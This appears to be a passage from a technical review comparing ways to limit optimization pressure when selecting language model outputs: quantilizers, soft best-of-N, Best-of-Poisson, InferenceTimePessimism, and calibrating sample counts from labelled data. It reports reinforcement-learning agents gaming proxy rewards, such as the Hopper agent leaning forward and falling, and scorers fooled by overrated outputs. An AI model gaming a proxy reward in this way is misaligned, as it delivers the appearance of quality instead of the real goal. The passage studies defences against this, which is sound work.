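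*when to use quantilization* applies this to extreme cases. If all outputs score about the same, the best setting is q = 1, because selection adds risk with almost no gain in score. If k is zero, maximizing over the outputs that the reference policy can produce is safe. For any k above zero, shrinking q to 0 would be worthwhile only if the average score rose faster than 1/q, which is impossible for a bounded score.

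The value of q need not be exact. In the one-in-100 example, every q between 0.065 and 0.307 gives higher true quality than the best N. Estimating k is harder, because a sample of labelled outputs can easily miss the rare outputs that account for most of k.

### Trials in games and with language models

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy score that differs from the real goal. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the true score penalizes this.

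The reference policy in each environment was a set of human demonstrations, with 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. Carey compared them with a network trained to imitate all the demonstrations and with an agent that used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

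The maximizing agents all gamed the proxy. The Hopper agent, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had better true scores than the maximizers in all three environments, but they didn't always beat plain imitation. With q = 0.01, which keeps about 38 demonstrations, the Hopper quantilizer did substantially better than imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including Video Pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee, because the proxy there can only overstate the true score. The results therefore don't follow the theory closely. Part of the mismatch may be because the networks only approximated the exact rule.

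Sriraman and Block's analysis is purely theoretical. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) was not designed to test quantilizing, but an appendix has some relevant figures for language models. Two reward models with 7 billion parameters ranked 50 answers to each mathematics problem, and the paper reports what share of the top K were correct. A quantilizer with q = K/50 picks at random from the top K, so this share is also the accuracy it would have had. The table gives this share in percent, and its first row is ordinary best-of-50.

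| Picks from the top | q | MATH, weaker scorer | MATH, better scorer | GSM8K, weaker scorer | GSM8K, better scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 80.8 | 84.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 46.9 | 50.3 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 81.8 |

With the weaker scorer, a random pick from the top ten beat the highest-scoring answer by 3.1 percentage points on MATH and 1.3 on GSM8K. With the better scorer, the highest-scoring answer was the best choice on both benchmarks. This is what one would expect if the weaker scorer's very highest scores were less reliable. But replacing the weaker scorer with the better one raised best-of-50 accuracy on MATH by 7.9 points, much more than any choice of q did.

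The case for switching to a quantilizer also depends on how well a developer can tune N. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever performance doesn't have to hold up as N grows, because a quantilizer's cap needs tuning too. *Whether or Where?* reports tests in which tuned caps on N did about as well on held-out data as a softer rule that favours high-ranked outputs without always taking the top one. That rule is not a quantilizer, but the result suggests that a developer with enough labelled outcomes to find a good N may gain little from a softer rule.

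## Other selection rules that limit pressure

A quantilizer treats all outputs in its top fraction alike, regardless of score. Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and InferenceTimePessimism favour higher-scoring outputs without always returning the highest-scoring one, and each has a setting that controls how strongly it favours them.

### Soft best-of-N

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, replaced best-of-N's last step with a weighted lottery. The program draws N candidates, gives each a weight of exp(λ × score), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. A larger λ means more pressure. (Their paper divides by λ instead of multiplying, so there a smaller λ means more pressure.)

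Suppose a coding assistant has drafted four patches. The table shows how often each would win.

| Patch's score | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 17.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 32.6% | 26.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 39.8% | 72.1% | 99.3% |

At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, so the user gets an ordinary sample from the reference policy. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches best-of-4. Unlike best-of-N, the rule depends on the scale of the scores. If a new grader marks out of 10 instead of out of 1, keeping the same λ has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten under the old grader.

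With λ fixed and N rising, the results approach the *tilted policy*, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales the total to 1. The tilted policy maximizes

average proxy score − (1/λ) × KL divergence,

so no other policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average score. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues show that λ can be as high as log(1 + 4Nε) while soft best-of-N stays within ε nats of the tilted policy. With 64 candidates and ε = 0.1, that allows a λ of about 3.3.

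A program could also sample the tilted policy exactly, by drawing one output at a time and accepting it with probability exp(λ × (score − 1)). At λ = 17 this takes 17 draws on average if scores are spread evenly, but up to 24 million if nearly all outputs score 0. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, reduce the computation by learning how readily to accept at each step of generation. In a test with a fixed prompt on a diffusion language model, which builds text by gradual refinement, their approximation scored about as well as best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries.

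### How far soft best-of-N moves the outputs

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence of soft best-of-N for scores between 0 and 1:

KL ≤ log[N / (1 + (N−1)e^−λ)].

The fraction inside the logarithm also caps the density ratio. It is the largest boost an output can get, and an output gets it by scoring 1 when the other N−1 candidates all score 0. The fraction never exceeds N or e^λ, so a fixed λ limits how much more likely any output can become, even with unlimited candidates.

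However, the bound can be much larger than the actual KL divergence. At λ = 2, the bound is 1.66 nats for N = 16 and approaches 2 nats as N grows. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted policy at λ = 2 is only 0.15 nats from the reference policy.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (October 2026) prove better bounds in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. They show that the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the reference policy is never larger than that of the tilted policy. In the evenly spread case, the divergence therefore stays below 0.15 nats at every N.

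They also give an upper bound that a developer can estimate without knowing any output's probability. If w₁ to w_N are the chances of picking each candidate in a batch, the developer computes

Σ wᵢ log(N·wᵢ)

and averages it over many batches. The four patches above give 0.12 nats at λ = 2 and 0.74 at λ = 10. The average exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a numerical search suggests that the largest excess is nearer 0.15. A developer with a divergence budget can lower λ until the average fits.

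This check should cover many kinds of prompt, because the same λ can produce very different divergences. In experiments with eight possible outputs, Phan and colleagues found a small divergence when the high-scoring outputs were already common and a much larger one when they were rare.

### When softness should help

Aminian and colleagues also bound *regret*, which is how far the average true quality falls short of the best possible. For scores between 0 and 1,

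regret ≤ e(λ) × (√A + √B) + √(2 log(1 + (A−1)/N)) + (log B)/λ.

Here 1/A is the probability that the reference policy gives to the outputs with the highest proxy score, and 1/B is the same for true quality. Both are measures of coverage. The scorer's error enters through

e(λ)² = (1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × error²)).

When λ is near 0, e(λ)² is the ordinary mean squared error, and as λ grows it approaches the largest squared error on any output. For the scorer that misjudges one output in 100, the error is 1 on those outputs and 0 on the rest, so e(λ)² is 0.01 near λ = 0, 0.18 at λ = 5, and close to 1 when λ is very large. A lower λ gives less weight to rare, severe errors, but it raises the last term of the regret bound, which measures the loss from not always taking the top score. For best-of-N, the last term disappears and the error term is at its maximum.

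Softness lowers the bound when the scorer's worst errors are much larger than its typical ones. This doesn't prove that softness improves true quality, because both rules may do much better than their bounds. The bound for best-of-N assumes the worst error from the start, so it shrinks as N grows, even though true quality can fall.

Aminian and colleagues sampled answers from a small open model, Olmo-2 1B, using prompts from a dataset for finding safety vulnerabilities. A language model judged the answers' true quality. When the researchers selected answers with the weaker of two reward models, quality fell at large N under best-of-N and fell less under soft best-of-N.

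### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, λ and N. Khalaf and colleagues wanted a rule with one setting that would come close to the tilted policy. Best-of-Poisson works in three steps:

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ. This distribution often describes counts of independent events, such as calls arriving in an hour.
2. Add 1, so that there is always at least one candidate, and call the result N.
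3. Run best-of-N.

The random N matters because of how each rule's boost rises with an output's score percentile, u. Under best-of-N the boost is a power of u, while under the tilted policy with evenly spread scores it is exponential in u. Averaging powers with Poisson weights produces an exponential. The winner falls below percentile u only if the first candidate does, which has probability u, and all the extra candidates do too, which has probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the boost:

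(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u)).

The second factor has the same exponential shape as the tilted policy. The first factor changes little near the top of the ranking, where most winners are. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that when the two policies have the same average score, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 7×10^−3 nats.

Best-of-N is also close to the best trade-off when scores are evenly spread. For an average percentile of 75%, the tilted policy and Best-of-Poisson both need 0.409 nats, while best-of-3 needs 0.432. Best-of-Poisson uses more draws than best-of-3, 3.6 on average. Its main practical advantage is that μ can take any value, so a developer can set a pressure between those of best-of-2 and best-of-3.

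The rule draws μ + 1 candidates on average, and across all requests it can make any output, including a rare harmful one, up to μ + 1 times as likely. But the number of draws varies, and at μ = 9 the rule draws more than 16 candidates for about 2% of requests.

The close match depends on the scores being evenly spread. Verdun and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs that have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 raises the middle output's share from 20% to 34%, although that output scores only slightly better than the worst one. Best-of-2 uses 0.084 nats of divergence, while the tilted policy reaches the same average score with 0.041. Best-of-Poisson has the same weakness because it also selects only by rank. Soft best-of-N avoids it by using the sizes of the scores.

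### InferenceTimePessimism

The tilted policy's boost grows exponentially with the score, so one badly overrated output can still gain a lot of probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule whose boost rises in a straight line above a cutoff τ:

boost = max(0, (score − τ)/β).

The developer sets β, and a smaller β means more pressure. The program computes τ for each prompt.

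**Normalizing.** The program draws N candidates and finds the cutoff τ at which their boosts average 1, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For the four patches above, β = 0.1 gives τ = 0.65 and boosts of 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. With β = 0.5, τ falls to 0.1 and the boosts are 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.6, so even the worst patch could be selected.

**Rejecting.** The program then checks up to N new candidates one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its boost divided by the boost for a perfect score. With β = 0.1, a perfect score of 1 would get a boost of 3.5, so the program accepts 71% of patches scoring 0.9 and 43% of those scoring 0.8. It gives the user the first patch it accepts. If it rejects all N, it draws one more and returns it without checking its score.

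This procedure approximates the policy that maximizes

average proxy score − (β/2) × chi-squared divergence.

Chi-squared divergence depends on the square of each output's boost, so the penalty for raising a boost further is proportional to its current size. At the best policy, this added penalty matches the added score for every output that keeps nonzero probability, which makes the boost a linear function of the score. Under a KL penalty, the added penalty grows only with the logarithm of the boost, so the tilted policy's boost is exponential in the score. InferenceTimePessimism approximates the best chi-squared policy because it estimates τ from a sample and can run out of candidates.

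Chi-squared divergence is a useful penalty here because it limits how much of the scorer's error a policy can exploit. If ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, the average error under another policy is at most √((1 + χ²)·ε²). From this, Huang and colleagues show that the rule's true quality falls short of any policy the developer wants to match by at most, up to a constant factor,

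√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where C is 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. A high β is too cautious and enlarges the middle term, while a low β trusts the scorer too much and enlarges the last.

Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the bound holds and doesn't depend on N. Extra candidates make τ more accurate and an acceptance more likely, but they don't raise the boost that β allows. True quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. Best-of-N uses N both to find good outputs and to limit pressure, so the error term in its bound grows with √N. The same analysis gives a formula for the ideal N, but even there the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while with a well-chosen β it shrinks as ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger.

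### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They collected about 20,000 answers per question and selected among them with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β they found. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single sample, for two of the drafting models.

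| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 | −5.6 | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| Armo-RM (8 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism clearly helped when used with the smallest reward model, but with the largest it lost about 10 points on Mistral-7B. Standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 for Mistral-7B.

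The full results are similar. Of 44 combinations of drafting model, benchmark and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-N had the higher average in 15, and the two tied in one, though many of the differences are within the noise. InferenceTimePessimism won ten of the 11 combinations that used the smallest reward model and tied the other, but it won only four of the 11 that used the largest.

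### Each rule suits a different distance

The next table compares the rules at the same win rate by proxy score, 94.1%. It assumes that scores are evenly spread and that any rule able to use many candidates has plenty of them.

| Rule | Setting | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 16 | 1.835 | 7.26 | 16 |
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 17 | 1.833 | 7.50 | 17 |
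| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 15.9 | 1.833 | 7.48 | 16.9 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.016 | 1.93 | 6.56 | 11.3 |
| Quantilizer | q = 2/17 | 2.14 | 7.50 | 8.5 |

As the theory behind each rule predicts, soft best-of-N has the lowest KL divergence, InferenceTimePessimism has the lowest chi-squared divergence, and the quantilizer has the lowest ratio. But soft best-of-N's KL divergence is only 0.002 nats below that of best-of-16, and it makes the top-scoring outputs slightly more likely. A developer mainly concerned about rare harmful outputs would gain more from either of the other two rules.

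The ranking is similar for true quality in the one-in-100 example. With many candidates and the best setting for each rule, true quality is 0.868 with a quantilizer, 0.849 with InferenceTimePessimism and 0.818 with soft best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson reaches 0.815 and best-of-N 0.822, at about ten draws each. The outputs this scorer overrates all have the very highest scores, so rules that favour those scores less do better. These rules would do worse with a scorer that is most reliable at the top.

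### Do these rules beat a well-tuned best-of-N?

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can't match their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, in the worst case, even with the ideal N. Yet in their experiments, best-of-N with a well-tuned N performed about as well. They think this is because answers were graded only as right or wrong, a case in which their theory also predicts that best-of-N does well. They expect a larger gap with finer measures of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct.

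In Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with trained reward models, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ similarly reached the same peak as best-of-N and then stayed almost level as N rose. The gain from soft best-of-N in Aminian's experiment also appeared at large N, beyond the point where a tuned best-of-N would stop. Sriraman and Block, who found tuned best-of-N optimal under win rates, warn that their own top-fraction rule may be too conservative in practice.

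*Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports more favourable results for a rule that estimates how heavy the upper tail of each prompt's scores is, then adjusts how strongly it favours high scores, using a penalty that lies between KL and chi-squared. The rule consistently beat best-of-N, soft best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. Part of the advantage may come from adapting to each prompt, which best-of-N could also do by varying N between prompts.

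The evidence supports these rules mainly as protection against setting N too high. They are most attractive when the scorer is weak or it is unclear at what sample count quality peaks. They still need tuning, since a badly chosen λ or β can make a rule underuse a good scorer or rely too much on a bad one. A developer could also combine any of them with a correction to the score itself, such as the caution penalty of Yu and colleagues.

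The table below compares the rules for scores between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Settings to tune | Largest density ratio | Extra compute | As N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | N | None | Pressure keeps rising, and quality may fall |
| Quantilizer | q | 1/q | Needs well over 1/q draws for its full advantage | Levels off at the top fraction q |
| Soft best-of-N | λ and N | N or e^λ, whichever is lower | None beyond the N draws | Levels off at the tilted policy |
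| Best-of-Poisson | μ | μ + 1 | Slightly more draws than best-of-N for the same average score | N is random, and raising μ has the same effect as raising N |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | 1 + 1/β, with many draws | A second set of draws unless it reuses the first, and more draws when β is small | Levels off, with a guarantee that doesn't weaken |

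## Setting the sample count from labelled outcomes

Every selection rule has at least one setting, and the best value depends on how the scorer errs, which the proxy score can't reveal. A developer who can establish the true quality of some outputs can measure it instead. For best-of-N, the setting is the sample count N, and choosing it takes six steps:

1. Draw a pool of samples for each of several hundred or more typical prompts, using the same reference policy that users will get, and score them all.
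2. Label some or all of the samples for true quality.
3. Estimate the true quality of best-of-N at each candidate N, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8.
4. Choose N from these estimates.
5. Check the chosen N on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
6. Start again when the model, its prompt, its temperature or the scorer changes.

One pool of labelled samples is enough to estimate the success rate of best-of-N for every N up to the pool's size. Suppose a pool holds four patches with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the middle two work. Of the six possible pairs, the 0.9 patch scores highest in three, the 0.8 patch in two and the 0.5 patch in one, so best-of-2 returns a working patch half the time. Best-of-3 returns one 25% of the time, and best-of-4 always returns the broken 0.9 patch. A real calibration averages these success rates over many prompts at each N.

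Sharing the pool also makes the curve smoother. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, drew a fresh batch for each N. For one model, the share of tasks solved both correctly and securely was 74.9% with 1 sample, 78.2% with 4, 74.4% with 8 and 86.3% with 16. The benchmark had only 119 tasks, so four more or fewer solved tasks change the share by 3.4 points. The fresh batches probably caused some of these jumps.

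### What to use as a label

Labels have to come from a better source than the scorer, or the scorer's errors will go undetected. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used a coding benchmark's original tests to select programs and a much larger set of hidden tests to label them. They point out that they would have missed the failures they found if they had also used the original tests for labelling.

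A panel of language models is a risky substitute, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Checking only the final answer can also be too lenient. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), automatic checking gave higher accuracy than manual checking at every N, partly because it passed solutions with faulty reasoning. A developer who labels automatically should therefore have people check a sample of the labels.

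The labels should also reflect how bad different failures are. Stroebl and colleagues let a program sample up to N solutions and submit the first to pass the original tests. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one lost some number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. If a wrong solution loses 4 points, submitting is worthwhile only when a passing solution has more than an 80% chance of being correct. With that penalty, the best N was 5 or less for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Easy tasks yield a passing solution within a few samples, so later samples go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. With larger penalties, it was sometimes best not to attempt the task.

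### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds the peak sample count from a pool in which every sample has a label. It first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the samples for that prompt. If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, then

true quality under best-of-N = ∫ r(u) × N·u^(N−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune treats N as continuous and finds where the derivative is zero:

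∫ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N log u is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones. At N = 10 it changes sign at about the 90th percentile, so increasing N slightly makes outputs above that point more common and outputs below it rarer. At the peak, the quality gained equals the quality lost.

In the one-in-100 example, r(u) = u/0.99 up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it. The integral then stops at 0.99, and the condition becomes

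1/(N+1) + N log 0.99 = 0, or N(N+1) = 1/(−log 0.99) ≈ 99.5.

The solution is N ≈ 9.49. HedgeTune rounds this to 9, which ties with 10 for the best result.

With real data, r(u) is estimated from a finite pool, so the result depends heavily on a few samples at the top. A pool of 100 samples from this scorer contains no fooling output 37% of the time. Labelled quality then rises up to the top of the ranking, the equation has no solution, and the developer would conclude that N can be as large as the budget allows. If the pool contains two fooling outputs, the answer is about 7, an error that does little harm. Missing the fooling outputs altogether is therefore the dangerous mistake, and pooling labels over many prompts makes it less likely.

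The derivative is also zero at the bottom of a dip. Khalaf and colleagues saw quality fall or stay flat and then recover at large N with some of their reward models, all trained on noisy labels. HedgeTune relies on quality changing direction at most once as N grows, which isn't true of every scorer. A developer should therefore plot the whole curve and confirm that the solution is a peak.

The same approach works for other selection rules. Under soft best-of-N, for example, the best λ is the one at which true quality and percentile are uncorrelated among the candidates in a batch, with each candidate weighted by its chance of being picked. Khalaf and colleagues warn that this version is harder to solve numerically and that their single-peak result doesn't cover this case.

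### One labelled response per prompt

HedgeTune needs a label for every sample in the pool. This is easy when hidden tests supply the labels but expensive when people do. The method of Schweisthal and colleagues (October 2026) needs only one labelled response per prompt, such as the one a user happened to rate, plus a pool of unlabelled samples from the same model.

A labelled response from the reference policy is evidence about best-of-N only to the extent that best-of-N would return it. The standard way to reuse such data is to weight each label by the density ratio, which normally requires the probability of the whole response. Many commercial models don't reveal this. Under best-of-N, however, the ratio depends only on rank. If a share F of the reference policy's outputs score no higher than the labelled response, and a share G score strictly lower, the weight is

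(F^N − G^N)/(F − G).

If responses never repeat, a labelled response has weight N·u^(N−1), where u is the probability that a new sample scores below it. The developer can estimate u as the fraction of pool samples that score below the labelled response. At N = 16, a response near the median has almost no weight, so its label provides almost no information.

Weighted labels alone give a noisy estimate, so the researchers add a *reward predictor*, a model that guesses true quality. For each prompt they compute

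predicted quality of the best-of-N winner + weight × (label − predicted quality of the labelled response),

and then average over prompts. They get the first term by averaging the predictor's guess over the winners of all size-N subsets of the pool, which a short formula does without listing the subsets. The same pool therefore provides both terms for every N. A larger pool reduces noise but isn't needed to remove bias. In a simulation at N = 256, the variance was 34% above that of an unlimited pool with 256 extra samples per prompt and 2% above it with 4,096.

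The second term corrects the predictor's errors. If the predictor rates every response 0.2 too high, the first term is 0.2 too high, and the second term subtracts 0.2 on average because the weights average 1. The errors also cancel on average if the predictor overrates only the outputs that the scorer also overrates, because each output is weighted by exactly how much more likely best-of-N makes it. The estimate is therefore correct on average even with a bad predictor, though a good one makes it more precise.

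Schweisthal and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 4,096 labels per run and a predictor that overrated the same outputs as the scorer.

| N | Method | Average error | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Predictor alone | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighted labels alone | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Both combined | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
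| 256 | Predictor alone | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighted labels alone | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Both combined | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The combined estimate stayed accurate on average at N = 256, but its interval was about nine times wider than at N = 8, because fewer labelled responses rank high enough to count as N grows. The effective number of labels is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of best-of-N, or about 2/N of the labels. To keep 100 effective labels, a developer needs about 430 labels at N = 8 and 3,200 at N = 64. A developer who can request new labels may do better to label the best-of-N winners at a few values of N, because each of those labels counts in full.

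### Two rules for choosing N

Schweisthal and colleagues compare two ways to choose N from the estimates. The first takes the N with the highest estimated true quality. With enough labels this finds the best candidate N, but when the estimates are noisy it favours an N whose quality was overestimated by chance, the same winner's curse that affects the choice of outputs.

The second rule, which they call *Safe Improvement*, estimates how much each N improves on a single sample and computes a lower confidence bound on that improvement. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Testing many values of N makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the bounds have to hold for all of them at once. The researchers simulate how large the errors in the estimates could be jointly and widen every bound to match. With 95% bounds and enough labels, the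 chosen N is worse than a single sample at most about 5% of the time.

They tested both rules on GSM8K, with three drafting models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and two small reward models as scorers. Each problem had 512 stored responses. In each of 100 runs, they revealed the correctness of one random response to each of 3,973 problems and chose N from powers of 2 up to 256. They then measured accuracy at the chosen N on 1,319 other problems. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with a single sample, in percentage points, and how often the chosen N lowered accuracy.

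| Scorer | Drafting model | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Harmful choices | Safe Improvement | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.51 | 0% | +3.98 | 0% |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +22.91 | 0% | +20.57 | 0% |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.07 | 0% | +14.12 | 0% |
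| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +2.91 | 0% | +2.23 | 0% |

When OASST, the weaker scorer, was used with Qwen3.5-4B, the best choice was N = 1 because any selection lowered accuracy. The highest-estimate rule typically chose N = 64 in this case. Safe Improvement usually chose N = 1, but made a harmful choice in 14% of runs, well above the intended 5%. At N = 256 on GSM8K, only about 25 of the 3,973 labels effectively counted, and the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the scorer and model. Also allowing N = 512 raised the rate of harmful choices from 12% to 24% with Llama and from 14% to 33% with Qwen. A developer should therefore exclude values of N for which too few labels effectively count, even if the formula produces an estimate.

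Caution lowered performance by up to about 3 points when the scorer was good, as with Skywork and Gemma. A developer with a strong scorer might reasonably prefer the highest estimate if errors would do little harm. Safe Improvement is the better default when the scorer is doubtful.

In all six cases, choosing N with the predictor alone gave a higher average accuracy than choosing the N with the highest combined estimate, although the predictor's intervals never contained the true accuracy from N = 4 upwards. The predictor's error was large but nearly the same at every N, so it barely affected which N looked best. Iyengar proves more generally that the loss from a poor choice depends on how much the prediction errors differ between settings. In one of his tests, on mathematics problems with a simulated checker, the largest prediction error averaged 11.1 percentage points, but the chosen setting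 was on average only 0.54 points below the best one. Choosing by the predictor alone can't be relied on when the predictor shares the scorer's blind spots. In Schweisthal's simulation with the worst predictor, it led to a harmful N in every run, while both rules based on the combined estimate avoided harm.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a method that starts from a limit on failures instead of the highest quality. The developer sets an acceptable failure rate, tests each candidate setting, and keeps only those that the data show, at a chosen confidence level, to be within the limit. If the limit is 1% and a single N is fixed in advance, 299 selected outputs with no failures give 95% confidence that the limit is met. With nine candidate values of N and a simple correction for testing them all, each value needs 517 outputs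 with no failures.

Near the peak, the curve is usually flat enough that a developer can choose a smaller N with little loss of quality. In the one-in-100 example, N = 6 gives a true quality of 0.807, compared with 0.822 at the peak, and lowers the cap on the rate of rare harmful outputs from 10 times their usual rate to 6 times.

### Checking, and starting again

The final check needs new prompts as well as new samples, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. It should compare the chosen N with N = 1, both on the new prompts. With 500 prompts and an accuracy near 80%, each accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a check of that size can confirm a large gain but can't distinguish N = 8 from N = 10. If the developer uses the check to pick a different N, checking that choice requires another set of unused prompts.

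A new drafting model can change the best N even if the scorer stays the same. Iyengar compared 17 models on the HumanEval coding benchmark, using its original tests as the checker. Those tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's passing programs are more often wrong. The two findings can both be true, since a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs but the ones it writes are more plausible.

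Graded scorers show a similar effect. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter version. The effect disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who upgrades the drafting model should therefore reset any threshold along with N.

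Iyengar's calibration method, SPLIT, makes the process fairly easy to repeat. It typically uses 8 to 64 labelled samples per task to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the checker errs, then predicts the success rate of each setting. On tasks it had not used, the best version of the method for each problem came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best setting. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one problem.

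SPLIT can also set the checker's strictness for each sample count N. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, an agent with one attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only patches that a judge model rated above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT used no threshold with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

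### Signs of a wrong setting

The clearest sign that N is too high is that the proxy score keeps rising with N while labelled quality stays flat or falls. Schweisthal and colleagues found that, with the OASST scorer, the average score of the selected responses rose with N even after accuracy had peaked. A team that tracks only the score after launch won't notice this, so it needs to keep labelling some responses.

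If the best N is the largest value tested, either quality is still rising or too few outputs in the pool fool the scorer for a fall to show. More labels on the highest-scoring samples can help determine which. If the best N moves from 4 to 64 when the developer repeats the calibration on a different half of the prompts, the estimates are mostly noise, and the smaller value is the safer choice.

Changes in what the selected outputs look like can also be a warning sign. The ranker in *Beyond Passing Tests* saw only a task's public example tests and preferred programs with fewer flagged issues. As N rose from 1 to 16, one model's maintainability issues fell from 21.4 to 10.0 per thousand lines, but more samples did not always improve the overall results. The review suggests, but could not confirm, that with larger batches the ranker more often picks a minimal program that passes the public examples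 but fails the hidden tests. A developer can look for this by comparing the length, format and style of selected outputs with those of ordinary samples.

### What average labels miss

Developers can learn very little about rare, severe harms from average quality. Even if all 3,973 labelled responses in a calibration like the GSM8K one were harmless, the reference policy's true harm rate could still be nearly 0.08%, by the 3/n rule for samples with no harmful outputs. At that rate, if the scorer ranks harmful outputs at the top, best-of-8 would return a harmful output in 0.6% of requests and best-of-256 in about 18%. A developer should therefore set one limit on N from the quality curve and another from the measured harm rate, and use the lower.

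Many slightly better outcomes can also offset a few very bad ones in an average. Farzaneh and Simeone describe tests that instead limit a high quantile of the loss, such as the loss that only 5% of outputs exceed. These tests catch moderately rare failures, but a disaster that happens once in 10,000 outputs doesn't affect the 95th percentile.

Differences in difficulty between prompts can be just as misleading. In Iyengar's example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

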